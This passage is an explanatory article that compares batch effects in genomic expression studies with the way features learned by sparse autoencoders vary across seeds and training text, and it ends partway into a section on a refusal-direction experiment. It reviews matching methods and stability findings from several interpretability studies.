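# Genomic batch effects and the reproducibility of features learned by sparse autoencoders

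## Expression data, learned dictionaries and what a batch effect is

A batch effect is a systematic difference between groups of measurements that comes from how a laboratory processed the samples, not from the samples themselves. Geneticists have worked on the problem for about twenty years, because their instruments measure thousands of genes at once and a change of reagent or operator can shift many of those measurements together. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) raise what looks like a similar problem. They are small neural networks that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to break that activity into a long list of simpler parts called features. When researchers retrain an SAE and change only something incidental, such as the random starting weights, they can get a different list. Whether lessons from genomics apply to SAEs depends on how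 similar the two problems are, given the details of both techniques.

### What an expression matrix records

A cell expresses a gene by copying it into RNA, and the amount of RNA from each gene differs between tissues and between healthy and diseased cells. Microarrays and RNA sequencing both measure these amounts for thousands of genes at once. A microarray is a chip with short strands of DNA fixed to it, and the RNA copies of each gene stick to their own spot and make it glow. RNA sequencing reads millions of fragments and counts how many come from each gene. Both methods produce a table with one row per sample and one column per gene, often with about twenty thousand columns and only a few dozen rows. Analysts then look for genes whose values differ between groups, such as patients and healthy volunteers.

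The entries in this table are instrument readings, not amounts of RNA. *Assessing and mitigating batch effects in large-scale omics studies* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2024) traces batch effects partly to this difference. Analysts assume that the reading I depends on a molecule's true abundance C through I = f(C), with the same f for every sample. In practice, f changes with the quality of reagent lots, the volumes that different operators pipette, machine calibration, and the temperature and humidity of the room, so the same C gives different readings. In one clinical trial the paper describes, a new RNA-extraction solution shifted a gene-based risk score, so the trial misclassified 162 patients, 28 of whom received incorrect or unnecessary chemotherapy.

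Laboratories can rarely avoid batch effects by processing all their samples together, because the equipment holds too few. In *Adjusting for Batch Effects in DNA Methylation Microarray Data, a Lesson Learned*, Price and Robinson (2018) measured DNA methylation (chemical marks on the DNA) with chips that hold twelve samples each. Their 84 samples filled seven chips, and the readings varied with the chip and with the sample's row on it. They suspected the cause was a washing step in which the chips stand upright for about three hours.

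### Confounding and balance

Hornung, Boulesteix and Causeur (2016), in *Combining location-and-scale batch effect adjustment with data cleaning by latent factor adjustment*, call the groups of observations that a study collects at different times, under different conditions or in different laboratories its batches. Batch effects are the systematic differences between batches that do not come from the biological signal. A simple model for one gene, which Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences …*, use throughout, puts the two influences side by side:

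$$Y_{ijr} = \alpha + \beta_j + \gamma_i + \epsilon_{ijr}$$

Here Y is the reading for sample r in batch i and study group j, α is a baseline, β is the effect of the group (ill or healthy, for example), γ is the effect of the batch, and ε is random noise.

Suppose four people give blood, two healthy and two ill, and that the disease has no effect whatever on some gene, whose true reading is 20 in everyone. The laboratory processes two samples on Monday and two on Tuesday. A new lot of reagent on Tuesday raises every reading by 10. Leaving out the noise, two ways of assigning the samples to days give these results:

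| Sample | Layout A: day | Layout A: reading | Layout B: day | Layout B: reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 1 | Monday | 20 | Monday | 20 |
| Healthy 2 | Monday | 20 | Tuesday | 30 |
| Ill 1 | Tuesday | 30 | Monday | 20 |
| Ill 2 | Tuesday | 30 | Tuesday | 30 |
| Ill minus healthy (means) | | 10 | | 0 |

In layout A the gene looks like a marker of the disease. This is confounding, in which a nuisance variable (here, the day) coincides with the comparison of interest, so the data cannot separate their effects. *Is it species or is it batch?* (Irizarry, 2015) sets out the algebra. The observed difference estimates only the sum of the disease effect and the batch effect. If the sum is 10, a disease effect of 7 and a batch effect of 3 fit the data as well as 3 and 7, or as the true values, 0 and 10. Recruiting four thousand people on the same plan would still give 10, with a smaller error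 bar. Irizarry warns that software cannot repair the problem afterwards, because no correction method can separate two effects that always coincide in the design.

Real studies have used layout A. Price and Robinson recount an earlier comparison of lean and obese men in which all the lean samples went onto four chips and all the obese samples onto another four. The analysis found 25,650 sites where methylation differed, at a false discovery rate of 5%. The same group then generated the data again, with lean and obese samples spread equally over the chips, and found no differing sites. This is fairly direct evidence that the chips had produced the first result.

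Layout B is a balanced design, meaning that every batch contains the study groups in the same proportions. Balance does not remove the shift, so the readings still scatter between 20 and 30, and an analyst who ignores the day will see a noisy gene and may miss a small real effect. But the shift affects both groups equally, so it does not distort the comparison between them within each day.

Many studies fall somewhere in between, with every group present in every batch but in unequal numbers. How much does that cost? In the model above, when the analysis accounts for the batches, the variance of the estimated difference between groups A and B is σ²/ν, where σ² is the variance of the noise and ν adds up a contribution from each batch:

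$$\nu = \sum_i \frac{1}{1/n_{iA} + 1/n_{iB}}$$

with n the number of samples from each group in batch i. Take twelve samples in two batches of six. An even split, three and three in each batch, gives ν = 3. If the first batch has five of A and one of B, and the second the reverse, ν falls to about 1.67, so the twelve samples do the work of fewer than seven. A batch that holds only one group contributes nothing at all, and if every batch is like that, ν is zero and we are back in layout A.

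### Replicates

Repeating a measurement helps only against the variation that the repetition samples. A technical replicate is a repeated measurement of the same sample, and captures the noise of the protocol and the equipment. A biological replicate is a measurement of a biologically distinct sample, such as another animal, and captures the variation between living things. Blainey, Krzywinski and Altman (2014), in *Replication*, simulated the expression of one gene in mouse liver cells to show how much the difference matters. They set the variance between animals to 1, between cells of one animal to 2, and between repeated measurements of one cell to 0.5. With a given number of animals, cells per animal and measurements per cell, the variance of the estimated mean is

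$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{animals}}} + \frac{2}{n_{\text{animals}}\,n_{\text{cells}}} + \frac{0.5}{n_{\text{animals}}\,n_{\text{cells}}\,n_{\text{measurements}}}$$

Forty-eight measurements on forty-eight animals reduce this to about 0.07. Forty-eight cells from a single animal leave it above 1, and adding more cells can't bring it below 1 because they don't reduce the first term. For a question about mice in general, those forty-eight cells count as only about two independent measurements. Blainey and colleagues call such cells pseudoreplicates.

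Technical replicates also disagree because of random sampling, which is unrelated to batches. A sequencing run of 30 million reads samples only about 0.0013% of the available material, and simulations in *RNA-seq*, a study of technical variability, reproduced the scatter between real replicates by random sampling alone. Averaging over more runs reduces this noise, but it does not reduce a batch effect if all the runs belong to one batch, because they share the same shift and will agree with each other. Dividing the same sample between batches exposes the shift. *Revisiting batch effect correction* gives the example of identical blood samples whose molecular profiles can differ substantially when a laboratory analyzes them in separate batches.

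### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer is called the activation, and in Pythia-70M, a small public model, it has 512 numbers. The numbers are hard to interpret individually because single neurons (the units that produce such numbers) tend to respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from a proposed explanation called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once. If this explanation is right, each activation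 is roughly a sum of a few vectors from a long list, called the dictionary, which one can try to learn.

Take an activation x with d numbers and a dictionary of n features, where n is larger than d. The older kind of SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, gives feature number i the strength

$$z_i = \text{ReLU}\big(u_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\big)$$

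and rebuilds the activation as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, v_i$$

The first formula is the encoder, and uᵢ is the encoder direction of feature i. The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from the activation, measures how far the result points along each direction, and adds a second offset cᵢ. The ReLU function then sets every negative value to zero. What remains is the strength of each feature on this token, and z is the list of all n strengths. The second formula is the decoder. It multiplies each feature's decoder vector vᵢ by that feature's strength and adds up the results, along with the offset b, to give x̂, the reconstruction. Training adjusts the vectors and offsets to lower the loss

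$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

over a very large number of activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the feature strengths, and the researcher chooses λ to set how much sparsity counts against accuracy.

An SAE could lower its L1 penalty without becoming any sparser by halving every feature strength and doubling the length of every decoder vector. Developers usually prevent this by fixing the decoder vectors at length one, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The penalty also reduces the strength of features that really are present. Gao and colleagues avoid this with the TopK rule, under which the encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. TopK needs no penalty, so the loss is the reconstruction error alone. They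 used this method to train a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. A later variant by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applies the limit to a whole training batch (the activations that an SAE processes in one training step) instead of to each activation.

As a toy example of these rules, suppose the activation is the point (1, 1) in a plane, with no offsets. A dictionary with a unit vector along the diagonal reconstructs it with one feature of strength 1.41. A dictionary with only the two axes needs two features of strength 1, for a total of 2. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the L1 penalty is lower for the first dictionary. Under a TopK rule with k = 2, they score equally. Other activations in the training text will usually narrow the choice, but the loss doesn't guarantee that they narrow it to one dictionary.

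Cunningham and colleagues, for example, describe a feature that is active almost only on apostrophes. Removing its contribution from the activation mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token. Other features in their dictionaries covered the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't".

### Why the features should belong to the model

Cunningham and colleagues suppose that every activation is a sparse combination of unknown vectors g₁, g₂ and so on, which they call the network's ground truth features. Their goal is a dictionary that contains a close match for each of these vectors. The definition does not depend on the SAE's seed or the text a researcher trains it on, so if one training run reached the goal, a second ought to reach it too.

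There are also practical reasons to want this. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that interpreting features takes a great deal of work, which must be repeated for every new dictionary if the features change from run to run. They add that steering (changing a model's behavior by turning a feature up or down) and unlearning both rely on the target being well defined.

Barez and colleagues advise researchers only to present a dictionary as one valid approximate decomposition among several, not as the true features. Which view is right matters more for some uses than for others. An engineer who uses a fixed dictionary to flag suspicious outputs can test whether the flag works, and need not care whether another seed would have found the same feature. But the claim that a model "has a feature for deception" is about the model, and it becomes doubtful if the feature disappears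 when a colleague retrains the SAE.

### The choices at issue

Anyone who trains an SAE has to make several choices that the model under study does not determine. The seed fixes the random starting weights. The training text determines which activations the SAE sees; for one experiment, Cunningham and colleagues used the first 10,000 documents of a public collection called the Pile, which gave about 7 million activations. The order of those activations and their grouping into training batches can also vary. Researchers must also choose which layer the SAE reads from. Gao and colleagues chose a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4 and three quarters of the way through the much smaller GPT-2, judging that a layer near the end would hold many features without being too specialized for predicting the next token. That is a reasonable choice, but another team could reasonably pick a different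 layer.

Any of these can end up in layout A. Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on a base model using web pages and another on the chat version of that model using conversations, and the second dictionary has features that the first lacks. Because both the model and the text changed, the researcher cannot tell from this comparison whether the new features are due to the model or the text.

A column in an expression matrix stands for the same gene in every batch, so researchers can compare readings across batches or subtract a shift. But two sparse autoencoder runs can learn dictionaries with the same features under different index numbers, as Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) note in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Researchers must therefore pair the features by similarity before they can say that anything has changed.

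These choices may not all act like a genomic batch. Retraining on the same activations with a new seed looks most like a technical replicate, and the variation it produces might be closer to the sampling noise of a sequencing run than to the effect of a bad lot of reagent. Changing the training text seems more likely to cause a systematic shift, although the text also determines which parts of the model's behavior the SAE is trained on. Training batches share a name with genomic batches, but whether their make-up and order have similar effects is an open question. Moving to another layer changes what is being measured, as sampling the kidney instead of the liver would, so it may not be a nuisance effect at all.

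## Seeds: the same data, many dictionaries

The mildest way to repeat an SAE experiment is to change only the seed, keeping the model, text and settings the same. In nearly all the studies below, the activations also arrive in the same order, so two runs differ only in their initial random weights. The learned features still differ considerably between runs, though how much depends on what counts as the same feature.

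### Matching two unordered lists

Researchers usually compare two features by the cosine similarity of their vectors,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Length plays no part. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated directions are almost perpendicular. For vectors of 768 numbers, the size of GPT-2's activations, the cosine of two random directions is usually within a few hundredths of zero, and even the best match for a random direction among 16,384 others is only about 0.15. The customary threshold of 0.7 is therefore far above chance. It is also some way from identity, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees.

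Given all the cosines between dictionary A and dictionary B, there are two common ways to pair the features. Nearest-neighbour matching gives each feature in A its most similar feature in B, and several features in A may end up with the same partner. Hungarian matching, named after the algorithm that computes it, allows each feature only one partner and chooses the pairs that make the total similarity as large as possible. Here is a small case in which they disagree:

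| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

A1 and A2 both resemble B1, as they might if run A had split one feature into two. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both with B1, so all three features in A pass the threshold, with an average cosine of 0.90. Under Hungarian matching, B1 can have only one partner. Pairing it with A1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 0.95 + 0.20 + 0.85 = 2.00. Pairing it with A2 leaves A1 with B2, for a total of 2.15. The algorithm chooses the larger total, so A1 is matched with B2 at 0.40 instead of B1 at 0.95. Two of the three features then pass, and the average cosine is 0.72.

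Both answers are right. Nearest-neighbour matching tests whether run B contains anything like a given feature, while Hungarian matching is better for judging whether the two dictionaries have the same contents. On real dictionaries the choice matters little. When Gerasimov and colleagues swapped one method for the other, 97.8% of the features matched by either method were matched by both.

The measured overlap between two dictionaries depends on which vectors a study compares and how it condenses the cosines into one number. Some studies use decoder vectors alone, while others require the encoder directions to agree as well. Some report the share of features with a cosine above 0.7, while Song and colleagues average the absolute cosines of all the pairs matched by the Hungarian algorithm and call the result the pairwise mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). The same average can correspond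 to very different shares. An average of 0.75 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.75, in which case all the features count as shared, or that half the pairs are at 1 and half at 0.5, in which case only half the features do.

Pairs of features with a higher cosine seem to be closer in meaning, at least as far as automatic descriptions capture it. Song and colleagues had a language model describe both features in each of a sample of matched pairs, and then rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, compared with 1.7 for pairs with a cosine around 0.1.

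### From two runs to nine

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) made seed dependence a prominent issue. They trained two TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP (one of the feedforward blocks that alternate with attention in a language model) in Pythia-160M, a larger relative of Pythia-70M. Each SAE had 32,768 features and trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Under their strict rule, a feature is shared only if Hungarian matching picks the same partner for it on the encoder directions and on the decoder vectors, and both cosines are at least 0.7.

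Only 42% of the features passed the threshold. The figure was 30% for Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, with 131,000 features per dictionary. The matched cosines fell into two groups, one high and one low, so a feature tended to have either a close counterpart or none. This makes the exact threshold somewhat less important.

They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. With nine dictionaries to compare, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This is a more surprising number than the 42%. Suppose that every feature had the same independent 42% chance of turning up in another run. The share missing from all eight others would then be

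$$(1 - 0.42)^8 \approx 0.013$$

or about 1%. The real figure is some twenty-seven times higher, so features must differ greatly in how likely they are to return. Some come back nearly every time and others hardly ever. Paulo and Belrose also found that the share of unmatched features, plotted against the number of runs, fits a curve that levels off above zero better than one that falls all the way. Nine runs are few for an extrapolation of that kind, but it suggests that a fair number of features would stay unmatched however many seeds one tried. Repeated sequencing runs of one sample close in on a value for each gene. Repeated SAE runs, on this evidence, keep turning up new columns for the table.

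To test whether the unmatched features were interpretable, Paulo and Belrose had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each feature from examples of text that activated it. The same model then used the explanation to guess which of 200 new passages activated the feature, when half of them did. Features that appeared in more runs scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865, where guessing would give 0.5. Its partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to short character groups inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second SAE might never have found the legal feature.

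The overlap also depended on the SAE's settings. Wider dictionaries overlapped less, as did TopK dictionaries with a larger k, while longer training increased the overlap. In an earlier post, EleutherAI, the research group both authors belong to, had put the shared portion at about 53% and also found more overlap between narrower dictionaries.

A synthetic experiment by Song and colleagues suggests one reason why extra width could reduce agreement between runs. They generated data from a known list of true features, so they could compare each learned dictionary with the truth and with other runs. When they gave the SAE 160 features to learn 80 true ones, the dictionaries matched the truth with an average cosine of 0.95 but matched each other at only 0.77. An SAE with spare capacity learns several good versions of the same true feature, and different runs end up with different versions. Disagreement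 between two runs therefore doesn't show that either is wrong. When they made the SAE too small, with 80 features for 800 true ones, the average cosine fell to 0.75 with the truth and 0.60 between runs.

The reconstruction loss can stop improving long before dictionaries from different seeds become similar, so a researcher who stops training when the loss flattens could stop far too early. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small network that does arithmetic modulo 113. The loss stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), when dictionaries from different seeds were no more alike than random ones. For TopK SAEs, the similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, to 0.73.

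### How often does a feature come back?

If features differ so much in how likely they are to return, it makes sense to estimate the likelihood for each one. Gerasimov and colleagues did this by brute force. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's seventh layer, each with k = 64 and 16,384 features, on a billion tokens in one fixed order. One dictionary serves as the anchor. For feature i of the anchor, with decoder vector vᵢ, the estimated reappearance probability is the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contain a counterpart:

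$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_j \cos\big(v_i, v_j^{(s)}\big) \ge 0.7\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the best match in dictionary s reaches 0.7, and 0 otherwise. A feature with counterparts in 19 of the 95 dictionaries scores 0.2.

The distribution has two peaks, one near 1 and a smaller one near 0, with an average of about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. By this rule, about 52% of the features are stable, 10% are unstable and 38% fall in between, so the two peaks don't divide the features cleanly into two kinds. The gap between the 0.75 average and Paulo and Belrose's 42% shouldn't be read as progress, because the two studies differ in model, in the part of the model they read, in width and in the matching rule (Gerasimov and colleagues match on decoder vectors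 alone).

Dictionary width had no consistent effect in this study. Increasing it from 16,384 to 65,536 features cut the share of unstable features from 22% to 9% on GPT-2's fourth layer, but raised it from 6% to 47% on Pythia-160M's seventh. Paulo and Belrose's finding that wider dictionaries overlap less therefore does not always hold.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable features matter by masking, which means setting chosen features to zero and seeing what gets worse. Unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, so a fair test has to mask more of the unstable ones. For every N stable features they masked, they masked 4N unstable ones in a separate trial, which, going by the firing rates, more than makes up for the difference. They measured the drop in explained variance (the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures).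 They also put the reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured the damage to its next-token predictions. Masking the stable features did much more harm on both measures.

Automatic explanations of unstable features tend to describe spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro", and 39% of them contain the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features. Explanations of stable features more often describe phrases and grammatical roles. A single run will find most of the main things a layer represents, but this is less reassuring for someone looking for a rare feature. Masking measures the average effect over ordinary text, so a feature that matters only in unusual circumstances would score low even if it mattered a great deal there.

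Gerasimov and colleagues also ran a null test, which checks whether the full analysis finds an effect in data known to contain none. They trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, as it should, but the automatic explanations could still score highly. This weakens the case for the unmatched features that Paulo and Belrose found interpretable. A high explanation score shows that a feature responds to a describable pattern in text, but an SAE can pick up such patterns from a network that has learned nothing.

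### One plane, many bases

If a feature from one run doesn't reappear in a second, it may have been an accident of the first run, or the second run may have captured the same part of the activations with a different set of vectors. A two-dimensional example is enough to show how the latter could happen.

Suppose that part of the activations varies only within a plane and is spread evenly over all directions. Feature strengths can't be negative, so an SAE needs at least three vectors to cover the plane. Run A learns unit vectors at 90, 210 and 330 degrees. Run B learns the same arrangement turned by 60 degrees, with vectors at 30, 150 and 270 degrees. In dictionary A, the point (1, 0) equals 0.58 times the vector at 90 degrees plus 1.15 times the vector at 330 degrees. In dictionary B, it equals 1.15 times the vector at 30 degrees plus 0.58 times the vector at 270 degrees. Both reconstructions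 are exact and use two features with the same total strength. Because the data are spread evenly over all directions, the two dictionaries also have the same overall loss.

Every vector in A is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in B, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5. At a matching threshold of 0.7, the two runs therefore share no features, even though they found the same plane. Any other rotation would have worked equally well, and the seed determines which one a run learns.

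To test whether something similar happens in real dictionaries, Gerasimov and colleagues collected the unstable features of one run and measured how many dimensions they occupy. The effective rank was 59% to 65% of the 768 available dimensions, compared with about 80% for an equally large set of stable features. The main directions of the unstable set accounted for the unstable features of a different run almost as well as for those of their own. The unstable features therefore seem to occupy the same region from seed to seed, even though the individual vectors change.

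They also recreated the mechanism in a synthetic space of 32 dimensions, where they placed 80 ordinary features and confined another 20 to a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the ordinary features almost perfectly from every seed, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

The synthetic model shows that a shared plane is enough to produce unstable features. The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker, because the subspace there spans about 460 of the 768 dimensions (60%), and even a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside a fixed subspace of that size. The overlap between runs is real evidence, but a subspace that large constrains the features much less than a plane does. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

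If two runs differ by a rotation within a shared plane, the plane is a property of the model, but the choice of vectors within it depends on the run. It would then be a mistake to label one of those vectors and call it a feature of the model, even though the vector helps to describe something real.

### Telling from a single run

Training 96 SAEs to find out which features of one can be trusted takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs in a single run that a feature is stable. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on the third layer of Pythia-70M, with three seeds for each of three values of k and a billion tokens per run. They call a feature stable if its best match reaches 0.7 in both other runs.

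| k | Stable share of all features | Features that fire at least 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64% | 97% |
| 128 | 56% | 89% |
| 256 | 3.4% | 21% |

The share falls as k rises, as it did for Paulo and Belrose, and it drops sharply at k = 256. Part of the reason is that 69% of the features there are dead, meaning that they never fire. A dead feature gets little or no training signal to move it toward a counterpart in another run. But dead features can't explain the whole drop, because only about 16% of the features that cleared the floor of 100 firings (in 1.3 million tokens) were stable. It may also matter that Pythia-70M's activations have just 512 dimensions, so an SAE that uses 256 features for each token is hardly sparse and can reach a good reconstruction in many ways.

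To predict which features are stable, Lim and colleagues computed six statistics for each feature, including how often it fires, how strongly, and how much worse the reconstruction gets without it. They combined these into a score with a simple logistic regression, which reached an AUROC of 0.869 at k = 64. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing gives 0.5. Firing frequency alone gave 0.610, which is better than guessing but still rather poor. Song and colleagues' results might lead one to expect a higher value, since they found that the average cosine between matched features rose from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most frequent.

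These scores cover only the clear cases. Lim and colleagues gave no label to features that matched in only one of the other two runs, and excluded them. A full dictionary contains many of these intermediate features, so classifying its features would be harder.

The best single predictor was neighbor crowding, with an AUROC of 0.816. Crowding is the average cosine between a feature's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Crowded features were more likely to recur across runs, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. They had reasoned that every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave features room to rotate, much as in the plane above.

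The link between crowding and stability might be purely geometric, because both are computed from cosines between decoder vectors. If dictionary B has many vectors in some region, any vector from A in that region will have a close match. Lim and colleagues checked this with a null test. They multiplied one dictionary by a random rotation, which preserves the distances and crowding within it but destroys its correspondence with the other dictionary. No pair then reached a cosine of 0.7, so they labelled the best-matching features as stable, in the same proportion as before. Crowding predicted these labels at chance level (AUROC 0.501), so density alone does not produce the effect.

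The rotation does not rule out that a crowded feature in A might pass the threshold by matching a different feature in a region that both runs share. So Lim and colleagues checked whether matched features fire on the same tokens. They do, with a median correlation of 0.90, and agreement was highest where crowding was greatest. The second-best match had a median correlation of 0.03 at most. This is good evidence that the matches are real, but it is weaker evidence about Gerasimov and colleagues' explanation of instability, which concerns the features that found no match. Still, if instability came mainly from rotation within small shared regions, one would expect crowded features to be the unstable ones, and here they are not. No experiment has yet reconciled the two results.

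The classifier also works on models it was not fitted to. Fitted on Pythia-70M, it scored within 0.012 of classifiers fitted directly on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 small it scored 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a classifier fitted directly on that model, but only after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's own averages and spreads. Without rescaling it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, because one of the statistics varies 142 times as much in GPT-2 and dominated the others. Genomic scores can fail on a new platform for the same reason.

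Like Gerasimov and colleagues and Paulo and Belrose, Lim and colleagues kept the data order fixed across seeds, and they suspect that this makes dictionaries easier to match. If so, two laboratories that shuffle their data independently should expect less agreement than all these figures show.

### Are TopK or ReLU dictionaries more stable?

The studies disagree on whether ReLU or TopK SAEs learn more consistent features across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty share more features across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, the published version of their position paper. Of the seven kinds of SAE they compared on the eighth layer of Pythia-160M, TopK and BatchTopK were the most consistent,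 with a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK. The ReLU SAEs were less consistent.

Each side has a theoretical argument. In the published version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out that the TopK rule is discontinuous. A tiny change in an activation can replace one of the top k features with another, which may give training more places to get stuck. The plane example suggests another reason. If the data in the plane lie mostly along A's three vectors, dictionary A needs one feature for a typical point where dictionary B needs two. As with the point (1, 1) earlier, an L1 penalty favours A, while a TopK rule with k = 2 favours neither, so the result depends on the seed. With k = 1, TopK would also favour A, which fits the finding that stability falls as k rises.

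Song and colleagues argue from a uniqueness theorem. Any two dictionaries that fit the same data must be identical, apart from the order and scaling of their features, if the SAE reconstructs the data perfectly and the data are varied enough. The theorem also assumes that two different lists of feature strengths, each with at most k active features, never produce the same activation. TopK SAEs have exactly k active features by construction, as the theorem requires. In a synthetic test with 16 true features and k = 3, they recovered the true features with an average cosine of 0.97, against 0.63 for ReLU SAEs.

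The theorem is correct but its conditions are severe. The number of examples that it asks for is

$$k \binom{n}{k}^2$$

where n is the number of features. With n = 16 and k = 3 this is already 940,800, and the synthetic test used 50,000. Evidently TopK can succeed with far fewer examples than the theorem requires. But for n = 16,384 and k = 64 the number is beyond anything a computer could process, and reconstructions of real activations are never perfect. Song and colleagues accept that on language models their result is an observation and not a guarantee.

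Gerasimov and colleagues favor ReLU. These are some of their figures for GPT-2's seventh layer, all from autoencoders with 16,384 features. JumpReLU is a variant in which each feature has its own learned threshold for firing.

| Kind of SAE | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
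| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With a similar number of active features, ReLU is much more stable than TopK but reconstructs the activations less well. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, but that doesn't seem to account for the whole difference in stability. ReLU with 91 active features and TopK with 32 have almost the same explained variance, yet a larger share of ReLU's features is stable. JumpReLU matches the best TopK reconstruction in the table with about a third as many unstable features.

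The leading explanation for why Song and colleagues saw the reverse is dead and rarely active features. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) points out the conflict without trying to settle it, and reports that Paulo and Belrose suggested this explanation during the review of their paper. PW-MCC averages over every feature, including dead ones. If live features match at 0.9 and dead ones at 0.15, a dictionary with 2% dead features scores 0.89 and one with 40% scores 0.60, although the live features are equally reproducible in both. Song and colleagues' own breakdown supports this explanation, since a large group of rarely active features lowers the average in their ReLU dictionaries. Almost no features are unstable in Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries, so few can have been dead.

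Tuning may also have contributed to the difference. Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave each kind of SAE its highest PW-MCC, while Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs at equal sparsity. One kind of SAE could therefore outperform another under the first method but not the second. The source of randomness does not explain the difference, since by Brzozowski and Chung's account both groups varied the starting weights and kept the order of the data fixed.

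The dead-feature explanation seems the most plausible of these, and it would mean that ReLU dictionaries are more reproducible as long as most of their features are alive. But the evidence has the same kind of gap as the methylation study of lean and obese men. Paulo and Belrose compared the kinds of SAE on GPT-2, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, while Song and colleagues compared them on Pythia-160M. The model changes along with the research group, its settings and its metric, so we can't rule out from the published numbers that ReLU is more stable on GPT-2 and TopK on Pythia.

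## Training text: web pages, chat data and the refusal direction

Every run in the seed experiments used the same text, usually in the same order. Two laboratories that train SAEs on the same model will probably choose different text, and their dictionaries could differ for three reasons. One laboratory may have used too little text, so its dictionary is unfinished. The laboratories may have drawn on different populations, such as web pages and conversations. Or they may have taken different random samples of equal size from one population, such as two halves of the same web crawl.

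"Data dependence" could refer to any of these, but they matter in different ways. More training should fix a shortage of data. A difference in population may not need fixing, because a model processes conversations differently from web pages, and each dictionary may be accurate for its own data. Only a difference between random samples is purely a nuisance, and it is more like the sampling noise between two sequencing runs than a batch effect.

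### Rebuilding a known direction

Judging which of two dictionaries is better is hard when nobody knows the model's true features. In 2024 four interpretability researchers avoided this problem by using a direction they already knew was important. Earlier work found that a chat model's refusal of harmful requests depends largely on a single direction in its activations. To compute it, the researchers took 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations at the last token for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. A good dictionary should express this direction with a few features.

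They trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. One saw 400 million tokens of the Pile. The other saw 400 million tokens of LmSys-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Both were ReLU SAEs with 32,768 features and identical settings. The researchers also wrapped the Pile documents in Qwen's chat format, so the format can't explain a difference between the two. Each SAE did better on its own kind of text:

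| Training text | Test text | Active features per token | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Conversations | 57 | 81.2% |
| Web text | Conversations | 75 | 75.4% |
| Conversations | Web text | 71 | 74.2% |
| Web text | Web text | 63 | 80.8% |

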